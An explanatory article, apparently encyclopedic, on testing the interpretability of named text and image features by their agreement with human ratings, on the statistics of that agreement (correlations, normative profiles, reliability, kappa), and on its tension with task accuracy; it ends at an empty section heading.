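# Agreement with human ratings as a test of interpretable features, and its conflict with task accuracy

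## Named features, human ratings and task accuracy

Many machine-learning models describe a text or an image as a list of numbers and make a prediction from that list. In some of these models, every number is a named feature, which means it has a readable name, such as "anger" or "family" for a text, or "black wing" for a photograph of a bird. If the names are right, a psychologist or a doctor can see which properties of an item went into a prediction. One way to check the names is to ask people to rate the same items under the same names and measure the agreement between their scores and the model's. Some models lose agreement when their developers train them for more accurate predictions, and researchers dispute whether this has to happen and how much it matters.

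In *SENTECON*, Lin and Morency (2023) had people rate 100 lines, including "This is totally your fault!" from the television series *Friends*, on 52 named categories, called topics. For each line, six raters scored each topic 0 if they could imagine no situation in which the speaker was expressing it, 1 if they could imagine at least one, and 2 if the most natural reading of the line clearly expressed it. The human score is the average of the six ratings. A model also scores each line on each topic. The figures below are invented to show what such data look like.

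| Topic | Average human rating (0 to 2) | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.83 | 0.41 |
| Certainty | 1.17 | 0.29 |
| Family | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Money | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Each number in the right-hand column is the value of a named feature of the line. Anger ranks first and money last in both columns. The columns differ in the middle, where the raters found certainty (presumably in "totally") and the model ranks family slightly higher.

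The two columns are also on different scales, and the model's scale is hard to interpret by itself. The code page for SenteCon, Lin and Morency's method, shows scores for two short sentences. "This is a test" gets 0.357 for writing and 0.321 for office, which seems reasonable, but it also gets 0.277 for ocean. That is more than "what do you mean" gets for any of the topics shown. A score of 0.277 therefore means little without other scores to compare it with, so researchers usually measure agreement by a correlation, which is higher the more closely high scores go with high ratings and low scores with low ones, up to 1 for a perfect match. *SCRIBE* (2026), which presents a system in which language models score words on semantic features, reports correlations with human ratings of 0.61, 0.69 and 0.67 for three language models, on words without any surrounding text.

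The *Friends* lines come from MELD, a public collection that also labels each line's emotion and sentiment. Task accuracy is how well a model predicts these labels from its features. A model can do well on this task whether or not its features agree with human ratings.

### Embeddings and their unnamed dimensions

Most modern language systems work with numbers that have no names. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov and Reif, 2016) defines an embedding as a map from input data to points in Euclidean space, but the word is also commonly used for the point itself, the list of numbers that stands for one text or image. The neural network that produces the list is called an encoder. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes how text encoders usually work. The first layer turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, and further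 layers transform these vectors. The last step averages the vectors, or takes the largest value in each position, to produce one vector whose length is the same for every text. MPNet, the encoder that Lin and Morency used, outputs 768 numbers per text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get nearby points.

In an ordinary data table a column has a meaning, such as a person's age. Smilkov and Reif point out that the axes of an embedding typically have none. The reason is partly mathematical. Suppose a model computes its prediction from an embedding *u* as *w* · *u* + *b*, where *w* holds one weight per dimension and *b* is a constant. Now rotate the embeddings of all texts by the same amount and rotate the weights to match. In symbols, an orthogonal matrix *Q* replaces *u* by *Q*ᵀ*u* and *w* by *Q*ᵀ*w*, and since *QQ*ᵀ is the identity,

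(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*ᵀ*u*) = *w* · *QQ*ᵀ*u* = *w* · *u*.

Rotating an embedding and its weights together leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, an embedding of (5, 0) with weights (2, 1) gives 10. A suitable rotation turns the embedding into (3, 4) and the weights into (0.4, 2.2), which gives 1.2 + 8.8, again 10. Yet the second coordinate has gone from 0 to 4, so if it were read as the amount of some property in the text, that amount would have risen from none to a good deal without any change to the text. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves that rotation preserves predictions for embeddings of categorical data and concludes that interpretation should not rest on the values of particular coordinates.

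Embeddings can still be interpretable in principle. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) also describes reading meaning off single axes as fragile, because the usual training methods fix an embedding only up to an unknown linear map. But it gives a statistical test for preferred directions in the embeddings of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one space, and then rotates the axes to line up with concepts. The names have to come from outside the prediction task, and someone has to check that they fit.

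### Counting words

The older way to get named numeric features is to use a lexicon, which maps words to categories. The standard example is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which experts compiled by hand for research in psychology. Its 2015 version has 6,548 words in 85 categories, including anger, family, money and religion. The program looks up each word of a text, counts the matches in each category, and divides each count by the number of words in the text. According to LIWC's help page, a positive-emotion score of 4.20 means that 4.20 percent of the words are positive-emotion words. If "fault" is the only word in "This is totally your fault!" that a lexicon lists under negative emotion, the sentence scores 20 for that category, because one of its five words matches.

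Anyone can check a LIWC score by hand, and LIWC is still in use. In *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026) value it as an auditable way to describe transcripts, which in their study came from five English and Chinese collections for depression research.

A word count ignores the words around each match. *Choosing the Right Words* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) examined LIWC, which then listed "play" under positive emotion. That suits a post about going to play with a pet, but not an invitation to a play at the theater or a question about which video files play on a games console, and "all work no play" expresses the opposite. Three judges read 1,000 Facebook posts, each containing a LIWC emotion word, and decided whether the word contributed to the emotion in question. By majority vote it did in 70.4 percent of cases,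 under a lenient standard that accepted "happy" in "Happy New Year". An annotator then sorted 100 of the failures by cause and found the wrong sense of a word in 38, plain negation in 16 and the wrong part of speech in 15. Among the cruder errors, the entry "numb*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, matched "number".

The error rate also depends heavily on the kind of text. Schwartz and colleagues cite an earlier check of LIWC on text from an online breast cancer support group, in which only 31 percent of the words it matched conveyed the emotion.

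Hand-written rules help with some of this. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), on the language of grievance, includes a lexicon method that reduces the weight of a match within 48 characters of a sign of negation, quotation or condemnation. The rule handles the easy cases but does little for a sentence whose meaning depends on the rest of the post, such as someone else's threat that the writer repeats in order to condemn it several lines later.

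### From an encoder to a label

An encoder processes the whole sentence, so "play" can affect the embedding differently in different contexts. It learns to do this in pre-training, when its developers train it on a very large body of text without a particular application in mind. Fine-tuning trains the encoder further on the labels of one task, such as the sentiment labels of the roughly 10,000 MELD lines that Lin and Morency set aside for training. This changes the encoder's weights (MPNet has about 109 million), so the same sentence gets a different embedding. The task's labels alone guide ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't use human ratings of anger or family.

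There are several ways to build named features on top of an encoder. SenteCon measures how close a sentence's embedding lies to the average embedding of the words that a lexicon lists under a topic. Another method uses no lexicon and has a language model answer a fixed list of yes/no questions about the text, such as "is the text about sports?", an example from Opitz and colleagues. Each dimension is then a 1 or a 0 named by its question, but a good description may take a great many questions. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) therefore arranges the questions in levels, and finds that when only a few are available, those from the shallower levels give better embeddings than a random selection of deeper ones.

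Between the features and the label there is often only a linear layer. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant. For a task with several possible labels it computes one such sum per label and picks the largest. Suppose that the sum for "negative sentiment" has weights of 5 for anger, 1 for certainty, −1 for family and 0 for money. With the model's scores in the table above, the line about whose fault it is gets

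5 × 0.41 + 1 × 0.29 − 1 × 0.31 + 0 × 0.19 = 2.03.

Anger contributes 2.05 of this, and the other topics nearly cancel out. The calculation shows only that the sum is high because the number named "anger" is high. A reader will conclude that the model classifies the line as negative because the line is angry. If the number actually tracks exclamation marks, that explanation is wrong, even if the prediction is correct. People collect ratings to check whether the number measures anger.

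Named features sometimes predict better than unnamed ones. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) compared named features written by a language model to embeddings from MiniLM, a small encoder. The named features were the strongest single source of information on Kickstarter and Amazon data, while the embeddings were strongest on Stack Overflow data. Combining them with the table's ordinary columns worked best on every dataset. Opitz and colleagues (2025) thought that question-based embeddings did not yet fully match the best ordinary embeddings, probably because it is hard to find a list of questions that works for all texts. Both comparisons concern accuracy, and a named feature can help prediction without matching what people understand by its name.

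The image classification version of this arrangement is the concept bottleneck model, a term Koh and colleagues introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the model predicts named concepts from the image, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and a second part predicts the label, such as arthritis severity, from those concepts alone. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) write the two parts as **a** = *f*(*X*) and **y** = **W**ᵀ**a**, where *X* is the image, **a** the list of concept scores and **W** the weights of a linear layer.

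*CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces the idea, which is older than the term, to attribute-based methods from 2009. Those methods needed people to mark the concepts in every training image. Many recent versions avoid that labor by taking the scores from CLIP, which can compare an image with the name of any concept. But if a collection has no human annotations, anyone who wants to check the names has nothing to compare the scores with.

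### Two questions and four views

Research on these models raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether agreement with people is the right test of an interpretable feature, and whether higher task accuracy must lower that agreement. An experiment in which agreement falls after fine-tuning bears on the second question but not the first. People who think agreement is a poor test can accept the result without concern, and even those who think it is the right test may hope that a different training method would avoid the loss.

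One view is that a feature is interpretable if its values match people's ratings of the concept it is named after. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) comes close to this view, since it defines the interpretability of such models by how accurately they detect concepts. Others hold that agreement with human ratings is the wrong test, or only part of the right one, because an explanation should also be faithful, meaning that it describes what the prediction depends on. Yeh and colleagues warn that a readable name is no evidence of faithfulness.

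Panousis and Marcos argue that there is a trade-off, in which a model becomes more accurate as its features match their names less closely, often because the features carry extra information about the label (leakage). The opposing view is that suitable definitions and training can avoid this trade-off. That view fits the aim of Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, who want features that predict the label and that independent auditors can also apply.

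## How agreement is calculated, and what a correlation across topics shows

To measure agreement, a researcher needs two tables, each with one row per text and one column per topic. One table holds the human ratings, usually averaged over several raters, and the other holds the model's scores. The figures given earlier for "This is totally your fault!" are one row from each table.

The usual measure of how well two lists of numbers match is Pearson's correlation coefficient. For pairs of numbers (*xₖ*, *yₖ*) with means *x̄* and *ȳ*, it is

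*r* = Σ(*xₖ* − *x̄*)(*yₖ* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*xₖ* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*yₖ* − *ȳ*)²].

A pair adds to the numerator when both of its numbers are on the same side of their means, and subtracts from it when they are on opposite sides. The denominator keeps *r* between −1 and 1. For the four topics in the earlier table, the numerator is 0.193 and the denominator is 0.224, so *r* is 0.86, even though certainty and family are in opposite orders in the two sets of numbers.

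The formula takes a list of pairs, and the two tables can supply that list in three ways.

| Correlation | Pairs that enter it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Across topics | All topics for one text (usually averaged over texts afterwards) | Do the model's scores rank the topics of this text as people do? |
| Across texts | All texts for one topic | Is the anger score higher in the texts where people see more anger? |
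| Pooled | Every cell of the two tables | Do high scores go with high ratings anywhere in the table? |

Which correlation to use depends on the purpose. A reader who wants to know what a single text is about needs the correlation across topics, which Lin and Morency chose for SenteCon. A psychologist who compares transcripts by their anger scores needs the correlation across texts. Anyone who wants to explain why a linear layer gave two texts different labels also needs the correlation across texts, since the labels can differ only if the features do.

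Correlations across texts also show which features work, if they are reported for each feature instead of averaged. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted personality scores with the self-reports of 518 interviewees. The best run reached correlations of 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness, but most methods had difficulty predicting openness.

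The same choice comes up in research on scoring machine-written text such as summaries. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 automatic scoring methods with human scores, using four ways of grouping the scores and three correlation coefficients. On a collection of summaries, no two of the 12 resulting measures ranked the scoring methods identically, and the rankings diverged more when the grouping changed than when the coefficient did. The pooled Pearson correlation gave the most stable rankings across random halves of the data. This stability does not prove that the pooled correlation measures the right thing. If some topics are common in every text and others rare, that difference will appear in both halves and keep the result stable.

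### A model that is right across topics and wrong across texts

The figures below are invented. "Affect" is LIWC's name for emotion of any kind.

| Text | Source | Social | Affect | Money | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | People | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| A | Model | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| B | People | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| B | Model | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| C | People | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
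| C | Model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

For text A, the correlation across topics is 1.163/1.194, or about 0.97. It is the same for text B and exactly 1 for text C, so the mean is about 0.98. The pooled correlation over all 12 cells is also 0.98, so the model looks almost perfect by either measure.

The columns give the opposite result. People rate A the most social text, then C, then B, while the model's social scores for A, C and B are 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. The correlation across texts is −1 for social, affect, money and death. Someone who used the model's money scores to find the text most concerned with money would pick B, the only text that people rated zero for money.

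Both results are correct. In all three texts, social and affect are common and money and death are rare, and the model's scores reflect this. The differences between texts are much smaller, and the model's scores reverse every one of them. Each number is the sum of the topic's average over the three texts and the text's deviation from that average. In the numerator for text A, the topic averages contribute 1.173, and the deviations, the only part that depends on how text A differs from the others, contribute −0.010. The cross terms between averages and deviations happen to cancel here.

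A model could do well on this measure without processing the texts. If it gave every text the scores 0.80, 0.80, 0.11 and 0.11, its mean correlation across topics would be 0.99, slightly higher than that of the model in the table.

Scores can also agree with human ratings across texts but not across topics. Suppose a model's scores are one tenth of the human ratings, plus an extra 0.5 for money and death. The correlation across texts is then 1 for every topic, but the mean correlation across topics is about −0.97, because money and death score higher than every other topic in every text. Offsets like this are plausible for scores that measure closeness between embeddings, since the average embedding of some topics' words may lie fairly close to almost any sentence. A linear layer can absorb the offsets in its constant, but they mislead a person who reads down the list of scores for one text.

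### The normative profile

Psychologists faced this problem decades before anyone scored texts with embeddings. In a typical study, people rate themselves on a list of personality traits, and someone who knows them well rates them on the same list. Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015), in *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, distinguish two ways to compare the ratings. Profile agreement is the correlation across traits for one person, and trait agreement is the correlation across people for one trait. If we replace people with texts and traits with topics, profile agreement becomes the correlation across topics for one text, and trait agreement becomes the correlation across texts for one topic.

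In the 1950s Lee Cronbach criticized research on profile agreement for mixing several components, including accuracy about the stereotype of a person. Allik and colleagues recount that nearly all such research then stopped for several decades, although the critical papers had suggested ways to separate the components.

Later work calls these components normativeness and distinctiveness, and *A Framework for Profile Similarity* (Furr, 2008) treats them as separate parts of similarity. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* (Borkenau and Leising, 2016) illustrates them with an imaginary man, Tim, who scores 5 for lazy, 7 for self-assured and 7 for friendly on scales from 0 to 9. The average person scores 3, 6 and 8, and these averages form the normative profile. Subtracting them from Tim's scores gives his distinctive profile of +2, +1 and −1. Tim is more friendly than lazy, as most people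 are, but he is lazier and less friendly than the average person.

Two people's raw profiles tend to be similar because both resemble the normative profile. Borkenau and Leising conclude that most of the agreement between any two raw profiles probably reflects differences between the trait averages. They cite an earlier study in which the average self-description and the average description by acquaintances correlated at 0.95, so the normative profile hardly depended on who supplied the ratings.

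The remedy is to subtract each topic's mean over the texts, separately in the human table and in the model's table, before correlating across topics. In the example the human means are 1.8, 1.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the model's are 0.80, 0.80, 0.11 and 0.11. For text A this leaves

people: +0.2, −0.2, +0.1, −0.1
model: −0.02, +0.02, −0.01, +0.01

and the correlation across topics falls from 0.97 to −1. Text B also gives −1. Text C matches the normative profile exactly, so nothing remains to correlate and *r* is undefined. The correlations across texts do not change, because subtracting a constant from a whole column has no effect on them.

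In real data the fall is smaller but still considerable. Allik and colleagues analyzed ratings of 4,115 people in four European samples on 30 traits. Mean profile agreement was 0.57 on the raw scores and 0.41 after they standardized each trait by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, found a more extreme case in emotion ratings, mostly from romantic couples. Most people rate positive emotions above negative ones, so the raw correlation was high for every couple at every moment and barely differed between similar and dissimilar moments. They recommend subtracting each variable's mean when all the profiles share a pattern like this.

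Allik and colleagues also show when the two kinds of agreement are equal on average. If every row and column of both tables has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each correlation is an average of products. With *N* texts, *K* topics, and standardized values *zᵢⱼ* and *wᵢⱼ* for text *i* and topic *j*, the correlation for one topic is Σᵢ *zᵢⱼwᵢⱼ* / *N*, and for one text it is Σⱼ *zᵢⱼwᵢⱼ* / *K*. Averaging the topic correlations over topics, or the text correlations over texts, gives the same result, the sum of all products divided by *NK*. On raw scores, the two averages differ, and the whole difference comes from the means and standard deviations of the rows and columns.

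Another way to deal with the normative profile is to measure how much agreement it produces by itself. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families*, which compares children with their parents, pairs each child with a mother and a father from other families, repeats this 1,000 times, and uses the average correlation in these false families as the reference value. For texts, the equivalent is to correlate the human ratings of one text with the model's scores for another. In the example above, these mismatched pairs correlate at 0.99 on average, higher than the 0.98 for the correct pairs. *A comparison of mean partialing and dual-hypothesis testing to evaluate stereotype effects* argues for testing observed similarity against chance similarity as well as against zero.

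A related correction can take place inside the model. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, found that embeddings of questionnaire items almost never gave negative correlations, even for opposed values. They attribute this to general features of language that all the items share, so they subtracted the questionnaire's average embedding from each item's embedding. If a topic score is the dot product *u* · *c* of a text's embedding *u* and a topic vector *c*, subtracting the average embedding *ū* is the same as subtracting the topic's mean score, because (*u* − *ū*) · *c* = *u* · *c* − *ū* · *c*. The equivalence is only approximate for SenteCon, which uses cosine similarity and so also divides by the lengths of the vectors.

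Subtracting the mean has drawbacks. The result depends on which texts supply the mean. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* computes separate averages for men and women because their normative profiles can differ, and a collection that mixes comedy dialogue with medical interviews would probably need separate averages too. The remaining deviations are also small and noisy. With six raters on a scale from 0 to 2, one rater moving one step changes the average by 0.17, which is about the size of the deviations in the example. Finally, the lines of a comedy series are more often about people than about death, and subtraction removes the credit a model should get for scores that reflect this. Borkenau and Leising recommend analyzing raw, normative and distinctive profiles side by side, which seems best for texts too.

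### Level, scale and zeros

Pearson's *r* stays the same if every value in one list is increased by a constant or multiplied by a positive number. It can therefore compare human ratings from 0 to 2 with model scores from about 0.1 to 0.8. But a high correlation does not justify reading a score as an amount. Suppose people rate three texts 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 for anger, and the model scores them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, but a reader who takes 0.9 out of 1 to mean "very angry" will be wrong about a text in which people see almost no anger.

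Research on profiles distinguishes three properties: shape (which values are high relative to the others), scatter (how widely the values spread) and elevation (their average). Correlations measure shape. If the two tables use the same scale, a measure of distance such as the mean absolute difference also reflects scatter and elevation. Carlier and colleagues compared 88 measures of profile similarity and are wary of Pearson's correlation even for shape, because it behaved like different groups of measures on different datasets. They prefer more robust measures such as Spearman's rank correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to the ranks of the values.

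Ranks are less helpful when most of the ratings are zero, because all the zeros tie. This is normal when the list of topics is long and the texts are short. If a line expresses two of 52 topics and the raters give the other 50 a zero, the correlation across topics depends almost entirely on the model's scores for those two. The 50 absent topics have no order in the ratings, but any spread in the model's scores for them lowers *r*.

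When the correlation is calculated across texts, the result for a rare topic can depend on a single text. Suppose raters give one of 100 lines a 2 for death and all the others a 0. If the model's death score for that line is *z* standard deviations above its mean, then *r* = *z* / √99. A score three standard deviations above the mean is a clear detection and may well be the highest of the 100, but the correlation is only 0.30. If no line mentions death, the ratings don't vary and *r* is undefined. A researcher who averages over topics has to leave such topics out and should report how many there were.

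Averaging over raters also loses information. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) give the example of an April Fools' Day joke about Donald Trump, which six people rated for offensiveness from 0 to 2. Three rated it 0 and three rated it 2, so the average is 1, the same as if all six had chosen 1. A model that gives the joke a score near 1 therefore agrees with the average but with none of the raters. Zhang and Çöltekin propose an index of opposition, 2 × min(*P*low, *P*high) × (1 − *P*mid), where *P*low, *P*mid and *P*high are the shares of low, middle and high ratings. The index is 1 for the joke and would be 0 if all six had rated it 1.

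### How reliable ratings limit the correlation

Because raters disagree, even a feature that captured exactly what they have in common would not correlate perfectly with their ratings. How far short it falls depends on inter-rater reliability, which researchers often measure with an intraclass correlation. In its simplest form, each rating is the sum of an overall mean, a component for the item and an error that is particular to the rater and the item. If σ*ₜ*² is the variance of the item components and σ*ₑ*² the variance of the errors, then

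reliability of one rating = σ*ₜ*² / (σ*ₜ*² + σ*ₑ*²)

reliability of a mean of *k* ratings = σ*ₜ*² / (σ*ₜ*² + σ*ₑ*² / *k*).

Averaging partly cancels the errors in individual ratings, so the mean of several ratings is more reliable than one rating. For example, if one rating has a reliability of 0.27, the mean of six has a reliability of about 0.69. Other versions of the coefficient treat consistent differences between lenient and strict raters separately, so a published value needs to be labelled with the version used.

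The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how unreliability affects a correlation. If the errors in two measurements are independent of each other and of everything else, they leave the expected covariance unchanged but add to the variances, which appear in the denominator of *r*. The observed correlation is therefore weaker than the correlation between the error-free values:

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*ₕ × *R*ₛ),

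where *R*ₕ is the reliability of the human ratings and *R*ₛ that of the model's scores. This weakening is called attenuation, and dividing the observed correlation by the square root corrects for it. A model that always gives the same text the same scores has no random error of its own, so *R*ₛ can be set to 1. Since the true correlation cannot exceed 1, the observed one then has a ceiling of √*R*ₕ.

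Lin and Morency report an average intraclass correlation of 0.686 for their ratings but do not state whether it applies to the mean of six ratings or to a single rater. If it is the reliability of the mean, the ceiling on a model's correlation with the ratings is √0.686, or about 0.83, and an observed correlation of 0.50 would be 0.60 after correction. Their confidence interval of 0.606 to 0.746 puts that ceiling between 0.78 and 0.86. If 0.686 is the reliability of a single rater, the mean of six has a reliability of 0.93 and the ceiling rises to 0.96. In that case, the model's errors would account for much more of the gap between an observed correlation of 0.50 and a perfect one.

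Agreement can remain weak after correction for measurement error. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* compares personality scores that two language models inferred from Facebook posts with the users' self-reports. After correction for error in the self-reports, the best correlations ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness.

The reliability must also be calculated for the same comparison as the correlation. Suppose one rater gives the human ratings in the example above, and another gives the same ratings with texts A and B exchanged. Over all 12 cells their ratings correlate at 0.95, because both raters find social and affect common and money and death rare, but on any single topic they correlate at −1. A pooled reliability calculated from their ratings would suggest a ceiling close to 1 for correlations across texts, even though the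 raters disagree about how the texts differ. A correlation across texts needs a reliability calculated across texts for each topic. If the topic means are subtracted before calculating the correlation, they must also be subtracted before calculating the reliability, which will usually be lower as a result.

Lin and Morency divided the 52 topics into five sets, gave each set its own rating task with six raters, and averaged the sets' intraclass correlations, which ranged from 0.580 to 0.730. If one set's raters were more generous than another's, its topics would have higher ratings in every line's profile. That would affect the correlation across topics, but a reliability calculated within each set would not reveal it. The 0.83 is therefore best treated as a rough guide to what a model could achieve.

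A model can agree with each human rater better than the raters agree with each other, so the correlation between two raters is not the ceiling. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.27, two raters will correlate at about 0.27, but a model that captured their shared judgment exactly would correlate with either of them at √0.27, or 0.52. High reliability also doesn't prove that the raters are right. If all six raters mark every swear word as anger, their ratings will be highly reliable, and a feature that only detects swear words will come close to the ceiling.

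### Yes/no features

Some features are answers to yes/no questions, as in the question-based embeddings described earlier, and people can answer the same questions. Accuracy, the share of texts on which the model and the people give the same answer, is a misleading measure of agreement for rare features. Suppose the model and the people give these answers to "Is the text about death?" for 100 texts:

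| | People: yes | People: no |
|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 2 | 3 |
| Model: no | 3 | 92 |

The accuracy is 94 percent, yet the model misses three of the five texts about death. A model that always answers "no" would be right 95 percent of the time. Labels for bird attributes in photographs have the same problem, since most birds lack most of the attributes.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. It is

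κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching answers and *p*ₑ the share to expect if both sides gave their "yes" answers equally often but at random. Here each side says "yes" to 5 percent of the texts, so *p*ₑ = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. This gives κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37. The model that always says "no" has a kappa of 0. Kappa also serves as a measure of inter-rater reliability when both sets of answers come from people. It depends on how common the feature is, though, so kappas for a rare topic and a common one are not directly comparable.

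Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that people confirm. In the table it is 2 out of 5, or 40 percent. Schwartz and colleagues measured LIWC's precision, since they checked only posts in which LIWC had found a match. Precision is useful to someone who will read or act on the texts a feature picks out, but it doesn't measure how many relevant texts the feature misses. That requires recall, which is the share of the people's "yes" answers that the model also gives. Calculating recall requires human labels for texts the model rejected.

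Precision can also apply to graded scores. A researcher can take the 20 texts with the highest money scores, ask people whether each is about money, and count the yes answers. This avoids choosing a cutoff on a scale with no natural zero, but the result depends on the length of the list and how common the topic is.

### Comparing two models on the same texts

To find out whether one model agrees with people better than another, researchers usually run both on the same texts. Lin and Morency calculated one correlation across topics per line for each method and compared the methods with paired *t*-tests. A paired test works with the difference between the two correlations for each text. If the differences have mean *d̄* and standard deviation *s*, and there are *n* texts, the test statistic is

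*t* = *d̄* / (*s* / √*n*).

Pairing helps because some texts, such as a line that consists of "What?", contain too little information for any model to do well. Suppose that one model reaches correlations of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 on five texts and another reaches 0.05, 0.22, 0.41, 0.53 and 0.64. The means, 0.44 and 0.37, are close compared to the spread within each list, and an unpaired test would give a *t* of only 0.46. But the first model scores 0.05 to 0.09 higher on every text, so the paired test gives a *t* of 9.9, which is strong evidence of a consistent difference even with five texts.

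The test assumes that the texts are independent, which is doubtful for consecutive lines of one conversation. Correlations across texts give only one value per topic, so the test would pair values by topic. Topics overlap in meaning (LIWC's affect category includes both positive and negative emotion), so 52 topics amount to fewer than 52 independent cases.

A permutation test can compare two methods on any of the three correlations, including the pooled one, which gives a single number per model. Gao and colleagues randomly decide whether to swap the two methods' scores for each item, then recalculate the difference in correlation, and repeat this process 1,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference is larger in absolute value than the observed one. Swapping makes sense only if the two methods' scales are comparable, so a LIWC percentage and a cosine similarity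 would need to be standardized first.

A small *p*-value from any of these tests applies only to the correlation tested. If one model's average scores per topic are closer to the human averages than another's, a paired test on correlations across topics can show a highly significant advantage for that model while it is no better, or even worse, at telling texts apart.

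## The view that agreement with people makes a feature interpretable

Researchers who treat agreement with human ratings as the test of an interpretable feature start from the fact that a feature's name matters only to the people who look at its scores. Renaming an "anger" feature "money" would not change a linear layer's predictions. But people take the name in its ordinary sense, so they expect a text with a high anger score to be angrier than a text with a low one. Whether that is true depends on which texts people would describe as angry, so someone has to ask them.

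Knowing how a developer built a feature is no substitute for checking it against human labels. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) gives an example involving "authority", a category from a theory of moral values. When researchers asked the language model GPT-4 a separate yes/no question about each of the theory's categories, it found only about 15 percent of the comments that human coders had marked as authority. In another study, the same model saw all the categories at once and chose authority far too often, and human coders agreed with only 13 to 19 percent of its choices. Both methods produced a feature named "authority", and it took human labels to reveal their different errors.

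Wang and colleagues conclude that "a feature name is not enough". An analyst who wants to check how much a model relies on a feature, or to change the feature's value, needs to know which new texts the feature will apply to.

### The codebook argument

Social scientists faced this problem long before anyone named the features of a neural network. To study categories such as aggressive language or deceptive reviews, they write a codebook that defines each category and explains how to apply it. Several coders then apply the codebook independently to the same documents. The researchers report the coders' agreement using a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Coders should reach substantial agreement on a category before anyone draws conclusions from it.

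A good codebook gives criteria for a category as well as typical words. For the moral category "care", Pita proposes asking whether the text refers to suffering or vulnerability, whether the welfare of a sentient being is at stake (as opposed to a merely negative feeling), and whether the writer takes a stance toward the suffering. A clinical report of an injury refers to suffering, but its writer takes no stance toward it, so the report doesn't count as care, however often the word "pain" appears.

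Wang and colleagues want to hold the features of machine-learning models to the same standard. The analogy is strong because a model that scores texts for anger is doing a human coder's job, and no careful researcher would publish conclusions based on a coder whose anger ratings bore little relation to everyone else's. People first have to agree with one another, because otherwise the feature's name has no shared meaning, and then the feature has to agree with them. *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, on the automatic scoring of students' written answers, includes a similar idea, "interchangeability", among its four principles of interpretability, and compares the features in its scoring system with the work of human annotators on the same task.

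Coders may disagree because the texts are unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examines whether coders' disagreement is related to a text's length, its share of rare words, and defects such as typing errors or incomplete sentences, which can obscure its meaning. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, a comparison of methods for measuring psychological attributes in text, finds that people also label a text more accurately when their cognitive or emotional abilities suit the attribute being measured. A weak correlation between a feature and human ratings may therefore come from unclear texts or unsuitable coders, and a researcher should rule out both before attributing it to the feature.

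### Construct validity

Psychologists call anxiety a construct, an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from what people say and do. A measure has construct validity if it measures the construct it claims to measure. Lee Cronbach, the critic of profile agreement, set out the idea with Paul Meehl in 1955. In their account, a theory connects the construct to other constructs and to things researchers can observe, and researchers check whether the measure behaves as the theory predicts.

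In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues explain what validity means for scores calculated from text. A score should correlate with other measures of the same or similar constructs (convergent validity) and not correlate highly with measures of unrelated ones (discriminant validity). If researchers treat one measure as the correct answer, as they often do with human judgments, a correlation with it shows criterion validity instead. Agreement between coders measures reliability.

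Wang and colleagues blur these distinctions when they write that social scientists call substantial agreement between coders "construct validity". Pita disagrees, because people and models can agree by making the same mistake. In one study Pita cites, ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negation as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

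How much this weakens the case for agreement depends on what the feature's name refers to. Readers' ratings are a poor guide to "attraction" if the word means what the daters felt. They are the right standard if it means how attracted the daters sound to a reader, and a feature that matches them then has the right name. "Anger" and "depression" are ambiguous in the same way, since they can describe a text or its writer. A claim about the writer needs evidence that readers' ratings can't provide, and Low and colleagues describe a more demanding test that could supply it. Researchers could randomly assign people to a relaxing task or one that induces anxiety, then ask them to write about how they feel. A valid anxiety score would be lower after the relaxing task.

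### Why a wrong name matters

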